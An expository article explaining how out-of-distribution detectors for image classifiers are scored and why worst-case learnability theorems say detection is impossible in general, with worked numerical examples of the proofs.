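# Why practical out-of-distribution detectors succeed when worst-case learning theory predicts failure

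## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers. Suppose a neural network trained to tell cats from dogs is given a photograph of an airplane. The network divides a total probability of one between its two labels, so it labels the airplane "cat" or "dog", sometimes with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that an airplane can have one of the features that separate cats from dogs while looking like neither animal. A detector is an additional check that should flag the airplane, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the image to a person.

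Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no method can succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data, yet simple detectors do reasonably well on the standard test sets. To explain this, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) suggested in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that real data and benchmarks may have "certain good properties", and that detectors may be encountering "average-case" samples. They left the matter to future work.

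### Familiar and unfamiliar data

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same probability distribution as the training set. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution, and the system encounters them only after training. In use, it receives a mix of both, in a proportion not known in advance.

Some authors, including Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, count an input as OOD if it lies outside the support of the ID distribution, which is the region of input space where that distribution places its probability. This definition is narrower than one that counts any input from a different distribution as OOD. If the training set held equal numbers of cat and dog photographs and users send nine dogs for every cat, the distribution has changed but its support has not, and no single photograph reveals the change.

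Two kinds of change matter for images. A semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training, such as the airplane. A covariate shift changes the appearance of an image but not its class, as with a blurred dog or a cartoon cat. Both produce images from a new distribution, but most benchmarks, and most of the literature, use "OOD" to mean only "of an unknown class", so a detector that flags a dog because it is blurred is making a mistake. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of tests, counts a blurry dog as ID because the correct label is still "dog". It calls the harder task of accepting such altered images while still flagging new classes "full-spectrum" detection.

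OOD data also differ in how closely they resemble the ID data. Near-OOD data are similar in content or style, as foxes would be for the cat and dog classifier, and far-OOD data are clearly different. The first edition of the suite, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as having only a semantic shift and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which are also collections of small object photographs. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery.

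This rule is difficult to apply to ImageNet, whose usual version has 1,000 varied classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the OOD sets for ImageNet by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" in that benchmark partly means "hard for existing detectors", so detectors are expected to do worse on the near sets.

### From a score to a decision

Nearly every detector computes one number for each input and compares it with a threshold. This number is the detector score, written $S(x)$ for an input $x$. By the usual convention a high score indicates ID data:

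$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \quad \text{otherwise flag it as OOD.}$$

Engineers normally set the threshold $\lambda$ from ID data alone, for example so that 95% of ID inputs pass. They learn nothing from this step about how many OOD inputs will pass.

The scores below are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained classifier without retraining it. Müller and Hein (2025) say in *Mahalanobis++* that practitioners mostly use post-hoc detectors because the best networks were trained on very large datasets, some of them private, and retraining these networks is usually not feasible.

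A classifier offers several places at which to take a reading. Its layers turn the image into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x)$. A last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

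### Four scores

**Maximum softmax probability.** The oldest of the four comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, the work that also gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The score is the probability of the predicted class:

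$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p(c \mid x).$$

The idea is that a classifier should be less confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel found this confidence useful for comparing inputs, since OOD inputs tend to get lower values than ID inputs even when both are high. They did not treat it as a true probability of being right. A network trained on handwritten digits, for example, gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

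**Energy.** Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Take two images with logits for cat and dog of (10, 4) and (6, 0). The difference is 6 in both cases, so both images get a maximum softmax probability of about 99.8%, although the first produced much larger logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

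$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}.$$

The energy itself is the negative of this quantity, and $T$ is a constant called the temperature, often 1. The sum acts as a smoothed maximum, so with $T = 1$ the two images score about 10.0 and 6.0. One reason to expect ID inputs to score higher is that the usual loss function pushes up the logit of the correct class for every training example. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an ID photograph and a picture of a house number softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

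When $T = 1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID data, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned from the outputs to the features. Their method computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around these averages. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

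$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by its usual spread. A displacement of 2 units counts as $(2/2)^2 = 1$ in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and as $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ where it is 0.5. An input therefore looks unusual if it differs from its nearest class in a direction where inputs within a class vary little.

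The formula models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, with the same shape for all classes. Lee and colleagues noted that features distributed this way lead to exactly the softmax form of classifier, but a softmax classifier can also have features that are distributed differently. Müller and Hein found that in some networks the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than the Gaussian model allows. In those networks, an image with a short feature vector could pass as ID whatever it showed, and plain black or single-colour images often did.

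**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian model after a statistical test rejected it for their features. They rescale every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, store the vectors of the training images, and measure how far a new input lies from its $k$-th closest stored vector $z_{(k)}$:

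$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert.$$

The nearest-neighbour method scores an input by its distance to its $k$-th nearest training example in feature space, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. This distance is small in crowded parts of feature space and large for isolated inputs. The method doesn't assume the in-distribution data has a particular shape, but it does assume that out-of-distribution inputs land away from that data, which depends on what the network learned.

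These four scores are the historical core of the field, and researchers still use all of them. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 post-hoc detectors, as did *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). Both comparisons include the original four and many detectors derived from them.

- From the softmax score come detectors such as MaxLogit, which uses the largest logit directly, and GEN. Li and colleagues still described the original as highly competitive in 2025.
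- The energy score usually serves as the last step of a longer procedure. ReAct clips unusually large feature values first, and ASH and SCALE prune or rescale them. *TriScore* (2026), from October of that year, subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, since some classes get large logits for no reason to do with the particular image.
- Relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ rescales the features to length one before measuring. On six of the eight networks that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was the best detector.
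- The nearest-neighbour score has changed least, and *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies it in essentially its original form.

Other current methods, ViM among them, combine features and logits in one score.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers grade a detector by giving it ID and OOD test inputs and measuring how much the two groups of scores overlap. The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

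For example, suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs score 0.7 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair an ID input with an OOD input. The ID input scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so five of the six pairs are correct and the AUROC is about 83%.

This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare a detector that uses softmax probability with one that uses negative squared distance. It also doesn't require a threshold. A working system does need one, and FPR95 measures performance at a particular threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only three ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold can be no higher than 0.6. The detector then accepts the OOD input at 0.7 and rejects the one at 0.3, giving an FPR95 of 50%,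 which is poor even though the same five scores look fairly good by the first measure.

Papers use FPR95 (false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) in two ways. Most of the papers above treat ID inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the small example, catching both OOD inputs means also flagging the ID input at 0.6, so FPR95 is 33% under their convention instead of 50%. Swapping the roles does not affect the AUROC.

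Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are in use. If a detector with an FPR95 of 20% receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are OOD, it flags 80 of the OOD images. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 ID images, which is 495, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

### What it means for detection to be learnable

These measures describe one detector on one pair of datasets, whereas a guarantee in learning theory must cover many pairs at once. In ordinary supervised learning, where training and test data come from the same distribution, a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough training examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that any permitted rule could reach. This must hold whichever distribution produced the data. The error may still be large, since the best permitted rule may itself be bad.

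In OOD detection, all the training examples are ID. The theory therefore defines a domain as one pair of an ID and an OOD distribution, and a domain space as the set of all pairs that a method must handle. The algorithm's designer may know the domain space but not which domain will occur. Detection is learnable on a domain space if a single algorithm, using only ID examples, comes close to the best possible error for every domain in it.

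Suppose the training photographs show forty breeds of dog, and the detector then receives a photograph of a forty-first. In one pair of ID and OOD distributions, the ID distribution covers all breeds, so the detector should accept the photograph. In another, the ID distribution covers only those forty and the OOD distribution covers the rest, so the detector should flag it. A modest training set could look the same in both cases. More photographs would help, because further breeds would turn up only in the first case. Uniform learnability requires one number of training photographs, fixed in advance, that is enough for every pair under consideration, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the pair, with no common upper limit.

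Both definitions are worst-case guarantees. Neither weights the pairs or averages over them, so an algorithm that did well on 999 pairs and failed on the thousandth would not meet either definition, however unusual that last pair was. Whether a method can meet them therefore depends heavily on which pairs the set includes. Fang and colleagues begin with the largest set, which contains all possible pairs.

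## What the impossibility theorems prove

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) answered its title question, which had been open, for several domain spaces. Fang and colleagues extended its results from error rates to AUROC in 2024. The negative theorems in these papers, and the later ones by Garov and Chaudhuri, hold for different reasons. Sometimes the algorithm has no access to the proportion of OOD inputs, sometimes the rules it can choose from are too coarse, and sometimes no finite sample is enough to identify the ID distribution.

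### Risk and learnability

A hypothesis is a rule $h$ that accepts or flags each input. The hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules an algorithm can choose from, for example all the rules that one network architecture can produce with different weights. In Fang and colleagues' framework, a rule also assigns a class to every input it accepts, and a wrong class counts as an error. Garov and Chaudhuri leave out the classes. Their simpler version is enough here because the impossibility results come from the decision to accept or flag.

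A rule can make two kinds of error. It can flag ID inputs, and it can accept OOD inputs:

$$R_{\text{in}}(h) = P_{x \sim D_{\text{in}}}(h \text{ flags } x), \qquad R_{\text{out}}(h) = P_{x \sim D_{\text{out}}}(h \text{ accepts } x).$$

If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs is OOD, the total error rate, or risk, is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

A rule that flags 5% of ID inputs and accepts 20% of OOD inputs has a risk of 6.5% when one input in ten is OOD. The underlying loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. (Garov and Chaudhuri print this loss the wrong way round, but their proofs use the correct version.)

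The algorithm receives independent draws from $D_{\text{in}}$ and returns a rule from $\mathcal{H}$. Its design can depend on the domain space $\mathcal{D}$ but not on the domain $D = (D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$. Garov and Chaudhuri define the two standards of learnability as follows.

- **Uniform learnability.** There are an algorithm and a function $N(\epsilon, \delta)$ such that, for all $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2 and every domain in $\mathcal{D}$, the algorithm makes at most $N(\epsilon, \delta)$ draws and, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns a rule $h$ with

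$$R^{\alpha}_D(h) \le \inf_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}_D(h') + \epsilon.$$

- **Non-uniform learnability.** There is an algorithm that achieves the same inequality, with the same probability, for all $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ and every domain, but no function $N$ has to limit its draws. It only has to stop with probability one.

Here $\inf$ is the lowest risk that rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can reach or approach. Non-uniform learnability requires the algorithm both to converge eventually and to determine from its own draws when it has enough of them.

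Fang and colleagues use the uniform standard, requiring the average excess risk to fall to zero, as the sample grows, at a rate common to all domains. Garov and Chaudhuri fix $\alpha$ and let the algorithm use it, whereas Fang and colleagues mostly study domain spaces in which $\alpha$ can take any value. A single rule, chosen without knowledge of $\alpha$, must then be nearly optimal for every value.

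### Overlapping distributions and the linear condition

Training data with no OOD inputs contain no information about how common such inputs will be, so the algorithm cannot adapt its rule to $\alpha$. The rule it returns has a fixed $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$, and its risk plotted against $\alpha$ is a straight line from $R_{\text{in}}$ to $R_{\text{out}}$. The lowest possible risk may come from a different rule at each value of $\alpha$, so its graph can be bent. When it is bent, no single rule's risk can stay close to the lowest possible risk at every $\alpha$.

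This observation leads to what Fang and colleagues call the linear condition. For every domain and every $\alpha$,

$$\inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha) \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

The left side can never be smaller than the right. Learnability requires them to be equal because a learning algorithm must do nearly as well as possible for all $\alpha$. It must therefore bring $R_{\text{in}}$ close to its minimum when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and $R_{\text{out}}$ close to its minimum when $\alpha$ is close to 1. The same rule serves in both cases, so it nearly attains both minima, and the two sides agree. Fang and colleagues proved that equality is both necessary and sufficient for a single pair of distributions with unknown $\alpha$. It remains necessary in larger domain spaces.

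The condition fails, for example, when ID inputs are uniform on $[0, 1]$ and OOD inputs are uniform on $[0.5, 1.5]$. A rule that accepts everything has $R_{\text{in}} = 0$, and a rule that flags everything has $R_{\text{out}} = 0$, so the right side of the condition is 0 for every $\alpha$. But the two distributions have the same density between 0.5 and 1, so a rule can't tell which one an input there came from. The minimum is reached either by accepting all of $[0, 1]$, which causes errors only on OOD inputs, or by accepting only the part below 0.5, which causes errors only on ID inputs.

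| Share of OOD inputs, $\alpha$ | Risk when accepting $[0, 1]$ | Risk when accepting $[0, 0.5)$ | Lowest possible risk | Value the linear condition requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A compromise does not help, because half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs fall in the overlap, where any decision is wrong for one of the two distributions. Therefore $R_{\text{in}} + R_{\text{out}} \ge 0.5$ for every rule, and at least one of these errors is 0.25 or more. The rule then falls short of the optimum by about 0.25 or more when OOD inputs are very rare, if that error is $R_{\text{in}}$, or when they are very common, if it is $R_{\text{out}}$.

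This argument does not involve training samples. An algorithm given exact descriptions of both distributions would fail in the same way, because it lacks only $\alpha$.

Fang and colleagues illustrated the effect with the energy score on simulated classes, using 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 training examples. The detector's risk formed a straight line in each case. The lowest possible risk also formed a straight line when the ID and OOD data were separate, but it formed a bent line when they overlapped, and more training data did not bring the detector's line closer to the bent one.

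They used the linear condition to prove that detection is not learnable in the total space, the domain space that contains every possible pair, unless all the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ accept the same inputs. To see why, suppose one rule accepts a point, another flags it, and both distributions always produce that point. The first rule makes no ID errors and the second makes no OOD errors, but every rule is wrong about one source or the other.

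In this example the ID and OOD data are identical, so nobody would expect a detector to tell them apart. The theorem for the total space is correct but not very informative about practice, because it uses pairs like this one to rule out a guarantee for all pairs.

### What changes when the share of OOD inputs is known

The overlap argument requires $\alpha$ to be unknown, so it does not apply under Garov and Chaudhuri's definitions. In the interval example, an algorithm given $\alpha = 0.1$ can return the rule that accepts $[0, 1]$, and one given $\alpha = 0.9$ can return the other rule. Each rule has the lowest possible risk for its $\alpha$. A domain space that contains only this pair is therefore learnable, although a quarter of the decisions are wrong at $\alpha = 0.5$. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that some domain spaces with overlapping supports become learnable in this way.

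Knowing $\alpha$ makes no difference in the realizable case, where some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ makes essentially no errors. Suppose the lowest risk is zero and an algorithm that uses a known $\alpha$ finds a rule with risk at most $\epsilon \cdot \min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}$. Then $R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{out}}$ are each at most $\epsilon$, so the rule's risk is at most $\epsilon$ for every other value of $\alpha$ too. For example, when $\alpha = 0.1$, reducing the total risk to 0.5% ensures that both errors are at most 5%.

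If the supports of the two distributions are disjoint, a rule that accepts the ID support and flags everything else is perfect. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains this rule, the unknown share causes no difficulty, but the learner must still find the rule.

### Overlap under AUROC

Fang and colleagues showed that overlap remains a problem under AUROC, even though AUROC does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. In this version, the algorithm returns a detector score $S$ instead of a rule, and it is not given the OOD distribution.

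For a fixed score, the AUROC against a mixture of two OOD distributions is the weighted average of the AUROCs against each. An algorithm trained only on ID data produces its score in the same way whichever OOD distribution comes later. If it is nearly optimal against both distributions and against their mixtures, the best achievable values must obey the same averaging law:

$$\sup_S \text{AUROC}(S; \beta D_{\text{out}} + (1-\beta) D'_{\text{out}}) = \beta \sup_S \text{AUROC}(S; D_{\text{out}}) + (1-\beta) \sup_S \text{AUROC}(S; D'_{\text{out}}),$$

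where $\beta$ is the weight of the first OOD distribution, the ID distribution is the same throughout, and $\sup$ stands for the highest value that the permitted scores can reach or approach.

In a simple example, the ID distribution produces two images, A and B, equally often. If the OOD distribution always produces A, the best score ranks B above A and reaches an AUROC of 75%, because the ID input scores higher when it is B and ties when it is A. If the OOD distribution always produces B, the best score ranks A above B and again reaches 75%. An even mixture of these two OOD distributions is identical to the ID distribution, so every score gets 50% instead of the 75% that the averaging law requires. Any single score therefore averages 50% over the two original cases and is at least 25 percentage points below the optimum in one of them.

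The corresponding theorem for AUROC requires only that two of the permitted scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Under that condition, no algorithm can learn out-of-distribution detection under AUROC for all pairs of distributions.

### Why disjoint supports are not enough

Fang and colleagues define the separate space as the set of all domains in which no input can come from both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sources. Each of these domains has a perfect detection rule, but a learner may be able to infer almost nothing about that rule from a finite sample.

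Suppose a random half of a million points are ID, all equally likely, and the other half are OOD. If the algorithm receives 1,000 training points, its sample contains at most 1,000 of the 500,000 ID points, or 0.2% of the ID probability. At least 999,000 points remain unseen. About half of them are ID, and nothing in the sample distinguishes these from the OOD points.

Suppose the algorithm accepts all the points it has seen and a share $q$ of the rest. On average over the possible divisions, it flags at least $0.998(1-q)$ of the ID probability and accepts about $q$ of the OOD probability. On a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, its error rate is at least

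$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.998(1-q) + q\right] = 0.499 + 0.001q.$$

No choice of $q$ brings this average over divisions below 49.9%, so any rule errs on about half of the test inputs on average. At least one division must therefore be that bad for the algorithm. In this domain space, knowing whether one point is ID gives no information about its neighbours. The positive theorems for OOD detection exclude this kind of arrangement.

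With a million points, drawing more samples would eventually help. An algorithm that accepts only inputs in its training sample never accepts an OOD input, and after about 1.15 million draws that sample contains roughly 90% of the ID points. But the required number of draws grows in proportion to the number of points, which has no upper limit in an infinite input space.

### Limiting the available rules

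Ordinary supervised learning faces a similar problem. If the labels of a million points were random, a learner given 1,000 of them could infer nothing about the rest. Theorists usually address this by restricting the hypothesis space and comparing the algorithm only with the best rule inside it.

The usual measure of the size of a hypothesis space is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A set of rules shatters a collection of points if, for every way of dividing the points into accepted and flagged, one of the rules produces that division. The VC dimension is the size of the largest collection the rules can shatter. For example, rules that accept an interval on the number line can produce all four divisions of two points. With three points, no interval can include the outer two and exclude the middle one, so the VC dimension of these rules is 2. In supervised learning with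 two labels, a hypothesis space is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, because a large enough sample then gives a good estimate of the error of every rule at once.

In OOD detection, the sample can give such an estimate only for $R_{\text{in}}$. It says nothing about $R_{\text{out}}$. Fang and colleagues proved that a finite VC dimension is not enough here, even with disjoint supports. Detection is not learnable in the separate space if the following conditions hold:

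- for every input, $\mathcal{H}$ contains at least one rule that flags it;
- the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, counting only the decisions to accept or flag, is finite;
- there is no upper limit on the number of inputs that a rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept.

Intervals meet all of these conditions, yet the linear condition can fail for them. Let the ID distribution be uniform over the odd numbers from 1 to 99, and let the OOD distribution always produce 50. Accepting everything from 1 to 99 makes $R_{\text{in}}$ zero, and accepting nothing makes $R_{\text{out}}$ zero. But any interval that contains odd numbers on both sides of 50 also contains 50. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the best choice is to accept only the numbers on one side, such as those from 1 to 49, which flags half of the ID inputs and gives a risk of 0.25. The linear condition therefore fails even though the supports do not overlap.

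A larger set of rules could include "accept the odd numbers", but a finite VC dimension guarantees that some other division would cause the same problem. Intervals can divide 100 points on a line in only 5,051 ways, while the number of possible divisions is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. For any finite VC dimension, the number of divisions that the rules can produce grows only like a power of the number of points, so most divisions of a large collection have no rule that comes close to matching them. Garov and Chaudhuri describe this as a lack of expressiveness in the hypothesis space, which more training data would not fix.

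The conditions are mild enough that ordinary neural networks meet them. Fang and colleagues note that feed-forward networks with suitable activation functions generally have a finite VC dimension, and that for any given input, some rule built from a fully connected network flags it as out-of-distribution.

The AUROC version for the separate space has a similar form. It requires that, for every input, some permitted score ranks that input below all others. It also considers the comparisons "input $x$ scores higher than input $x'$" that the permitted scores produce, and requires this set of comparisons to have a finite VC dimension $d$. Detection is then not learnable under AUROC if the number of possible inputs is at least

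$$(28d + 14)\log(14d + 7).$$

This version also applies to finite input spaces if they are large enough. With $d$ equal to one million and a natural logarithm, the threshold is about 460 million inputs. CIFAR-10 images have only 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, but they allow $256^{3072}$ different inputs. The theorem therefore cannot be ruled out for digital images just because they can take only finitely many forms.

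### No free lunch with unrestricted rules

If coarse rules were the only obstacle, a richer hypothesis space would remove it. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore let the algorithm return any rule, and they apply the idea of VC dimension to the domain space instead of to the rules. A domain space shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the points into two groups, it contains a domain whose ID support includes all of the first group and none of the second, and whose OOD support includes all of the second group and none of the first.

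One no-free-lunch theorem shows that detection is not uniformly learnable, even if the hypothesis space includes every possible rule, when the domain space meets two conditions. The domain space must shatter arbitrarily large collections, and if it contains one domain with certain supports, it must contain all domains with those supports.

The proof is a general form of the million-point example. Suppose an algorithm uses at most $N$ draws. Choose $3N$ points that the domain space shatters, make a random $2N$ of them ID, and make the remaining $N$ OOD, with nearly all the probability spread evenly within each group. The sample reveals at most half of the ID points. For each unseen point, the algorithm either flags it and risks an ID error or accepts it and risks an OOD error. Adding up the smaller of the two expected errors over all unseen points gives a risk of at least

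$$\min\left\{\alpha, \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\right\}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is 25%. The million-point example gives nearly 50% because its sample covers only 0.2% of the ID points instead of up to half of them. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a version that replaces the individual points with small regions, which extends the theorem to distributions with ordinary densities.

A finite VC dimension of the domain space does not make detection learnable either. In one of their examples, the inputs are the whole numbers. The ID distribution spreads nearly all its probability evenly over the numbers from 1 to $n$, except for one number $m$ that it never produces, and places the small remainder on numbers above $n$. The OOD distribution always produces $m$. The possible ID supports differ only in which number is missing, and they have a VC dimension of 1, as do the OOD supports. But if $n$ is about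 twice the sample size, the sample omits many other numbers by chance, and the algorithm cannot identify which of the unseen numbers is $m$. The same lower bound on the risk applies.

However, this example is non-uniformly learnable by an algorithm that accepts only the numbers it has already drawn. The algorithm never accepts $m$, and its ID errors shrink as it draws more. It can periodically use fresh draws to estimate the share of ID inputs it still flags, and stop when that share is small enough. The number of draws depends on $n$, which differs between domains, so no single limit works for all domains, but the algorithm always stops.

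### Failure without a limit on the sample

Accepting only inputs that have already appeared works for whole numbers because each number has a positive probability. On a continuous interval, each point has probability zero, so a finite set of accepted points covers none of the ID distribution. An algorithm therefore has to accept inputs between its training points, where an OOD input may lie.

Garov and Chaudhuri used this difficulty to prove that the separate space is not even non-uniformly learnable. They showed that for any algorithm that stops with probability one, there is a domain with disjoint supports on which its expected risk is at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. The hypothesis space again includes every rule, and the algorithm can make any number of draws. The proof compares the algorithm's behaviour on two kinds of ID distribution.

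1. Run the algorithm on an ID distribution that is uniform on $[0, 1]$. It stops with probability one, so there is some number $M$ such that it almost always stops within $M$ draws.
2. Cut a gap of width $\epsilon$ out of the interval and move the missing probability to a distant point, for instance to 3. Place all the OOD probability on one point $y$ inside the gap. The supports are now disjoint.
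3. Choose $\epsilon$ far smaller than $1/M$. The probability that any of the $M$ draws from the uniform distribution would have landed in the gap is at most $M\epsilon$. Apart from this small probability, the algorithm receives the same sample in both situations and returns the same rule.
4. Let $\lambda$ be the algorithm's largest expected risk over all these domains. Accepting $y$ costs a risk of $\alpha$ on the domain with the gap, so the algorithm accepts $y$ with a probability of at most about $\lambda/\alpha$.
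5. The gap could have been anywhere, so the same limit applies to every $y$ in the interval. On average, the algorithm therefore accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of $[0, 1]$. On the original uniform distribution it flags the rest, and its risk there is at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$.
6. This risk cannot exceed $\lambda$ either. Solving $\lambda \ge (1-\alpha)(1-\lambda/\alpha)$ gives $\lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha)$.

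Unlimited sampling does not help because of the order of the steps. The algorithm may draw any number of samples, but on the uniform distribution it must eventually stop, and there is always a gap too narrow for it to have detected by then. If it kept sampling until it had ruled out every possible gap, it would never stop.

On the hardest of these domains, no algorithm can guarantee a lower risk than a constant answer. The bound at $\alpha = 0.5$ is only 25%, while a rule that accepts everything or flags everything errs half the time, but the bound is lower because the proof ignores the ID errors on the domains with a gap. If an algorithm accepts an average share $v$ of the interval and the gap is at a random place, the algorithm's average risk is about $\alpha v + (1-\alpha)(1-v)$. This is never less than $\min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}$, the risk of the better constant rule.

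The OOD distribution in this construction always produces the same point, but Garov and Chaudhuri remark that one can modify the construction to use only distributions with densities. The modification does not contradict their positive results, because those results assume a limit, fixed in advance, on how sharply a density may change.

### A conjecture about compatible rules

The domains with a gap also settled a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about what they call the compatibility condition. The condition holds if, for each ID distribution in the domain space and any tolerance $\epsilon$, the hypothesis space contains a single rule that is within $\epsilon$ of both the lowest $R_{\text{in}}$ and the lowest $R_{\text{out}}$ for every OOD distribution that may accompany that ID distribution. They proved that, for a bounded input space and a finite list of possible ID distributions, detection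 is learnable exactly when this condition holds. According to Garov and Chaudhuri, Fang and colleagues conjectured that such a condition would also be enough in general, provided that the hypothesis space is learnable in the supervised sense.

Garov and Chaudhuri disproved the conjecture with a hypothesis space of VC dimension 1, in which each rule accepts all of $[0, 1]$ except one point. For every domain with a gap, one of these rules flags the OOD point and accepts nearly all the ID data. The gap argument still applies, so detection is not learnable.

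As printed, the counterexample applies to a weaker form of the condition, in which each domain may have its own good rule. Compatibility requires one rule that works for every OOD point that could lie in the same gap, so a rule that flags only one point does not qualify. The printed rules also flag the ID point at 3. Rules that flag one interval and accept everything else fix both problems, and they have VC dimension 2. The rule that flags exactly the gap makes no errors, wherever in the gap the OOD point lies. The conjecture is therefore also false in the stricter form.

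The difference between a finite and an infinite list of ID distributions explains the result. With a finite list, the algorithm can identify the right distribution from enough draws and use the rule compatible with it. With infinitely many possible gaps, each ID distribution still has a good rule, but the algorithm cannot determine from the sample which rule to use.

### Choosing the OOD data after the detector

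All the theorems so far concern an algorithm that may return different rules for different samples. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) gives a result about a fixed detector. For any such detector and any ID distribution, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing.

The proof takes two lines. Let $F$ be the set of inputs that the detector flags, and let ID and OOD inputs be equally common. The error rate is

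$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_{\text{in}}(F) + 1 - P_{\text{out}}(F)\right],$$

where $P_{\text{in}}(F)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(F)$ are the shares of ID and OOD inputs in $F$. This is at least one half whenever the detector flags no larger a share of OOD inputs than of ID inputs, and one can always choose an OOD distribution with that property. For a detector that flags 5% of ID inputs, an OOD distribution made up entirely of inputs that it accepts gives an error rate of 52.5%. If the cat and dog detector accepts one photograph of an airplane, a source that sends only that photograph is sufficient.

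This theorem is much easier to prove than those of Garov and Chaudhuri because the OOD distribution may depend on the trained detector, including any accidental weakness it has. In their proofs, the domain may depend on the algorithm, but it is fixed before the algorithm draws its sample. This theorem also permits the OOD distribution to equal the ID distribution, in which case no detector can do better than guessing.

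Seleznova and colleagues conclude that the task needs a different definition. If a detector has to minimise errors against a particular OOD distribution, the correct decision about an input depends on whether the ID or the OOD distribution is more likely to produce it. The same photograph might then count as ID against one OOD source and as OOD against another, even though the classifier can label it equally well in both cases. They propose that a detector should instead recover the support of the ID distribution and flag everything outside it. A detector that did this perfectly would make no errors against any OOD distribution with a disjoint support, so the short theorem would not rule it out in that setting. The gap argument still applies to training such a detector because, without further assumptions about the data, no finite sample determines where the support ends.

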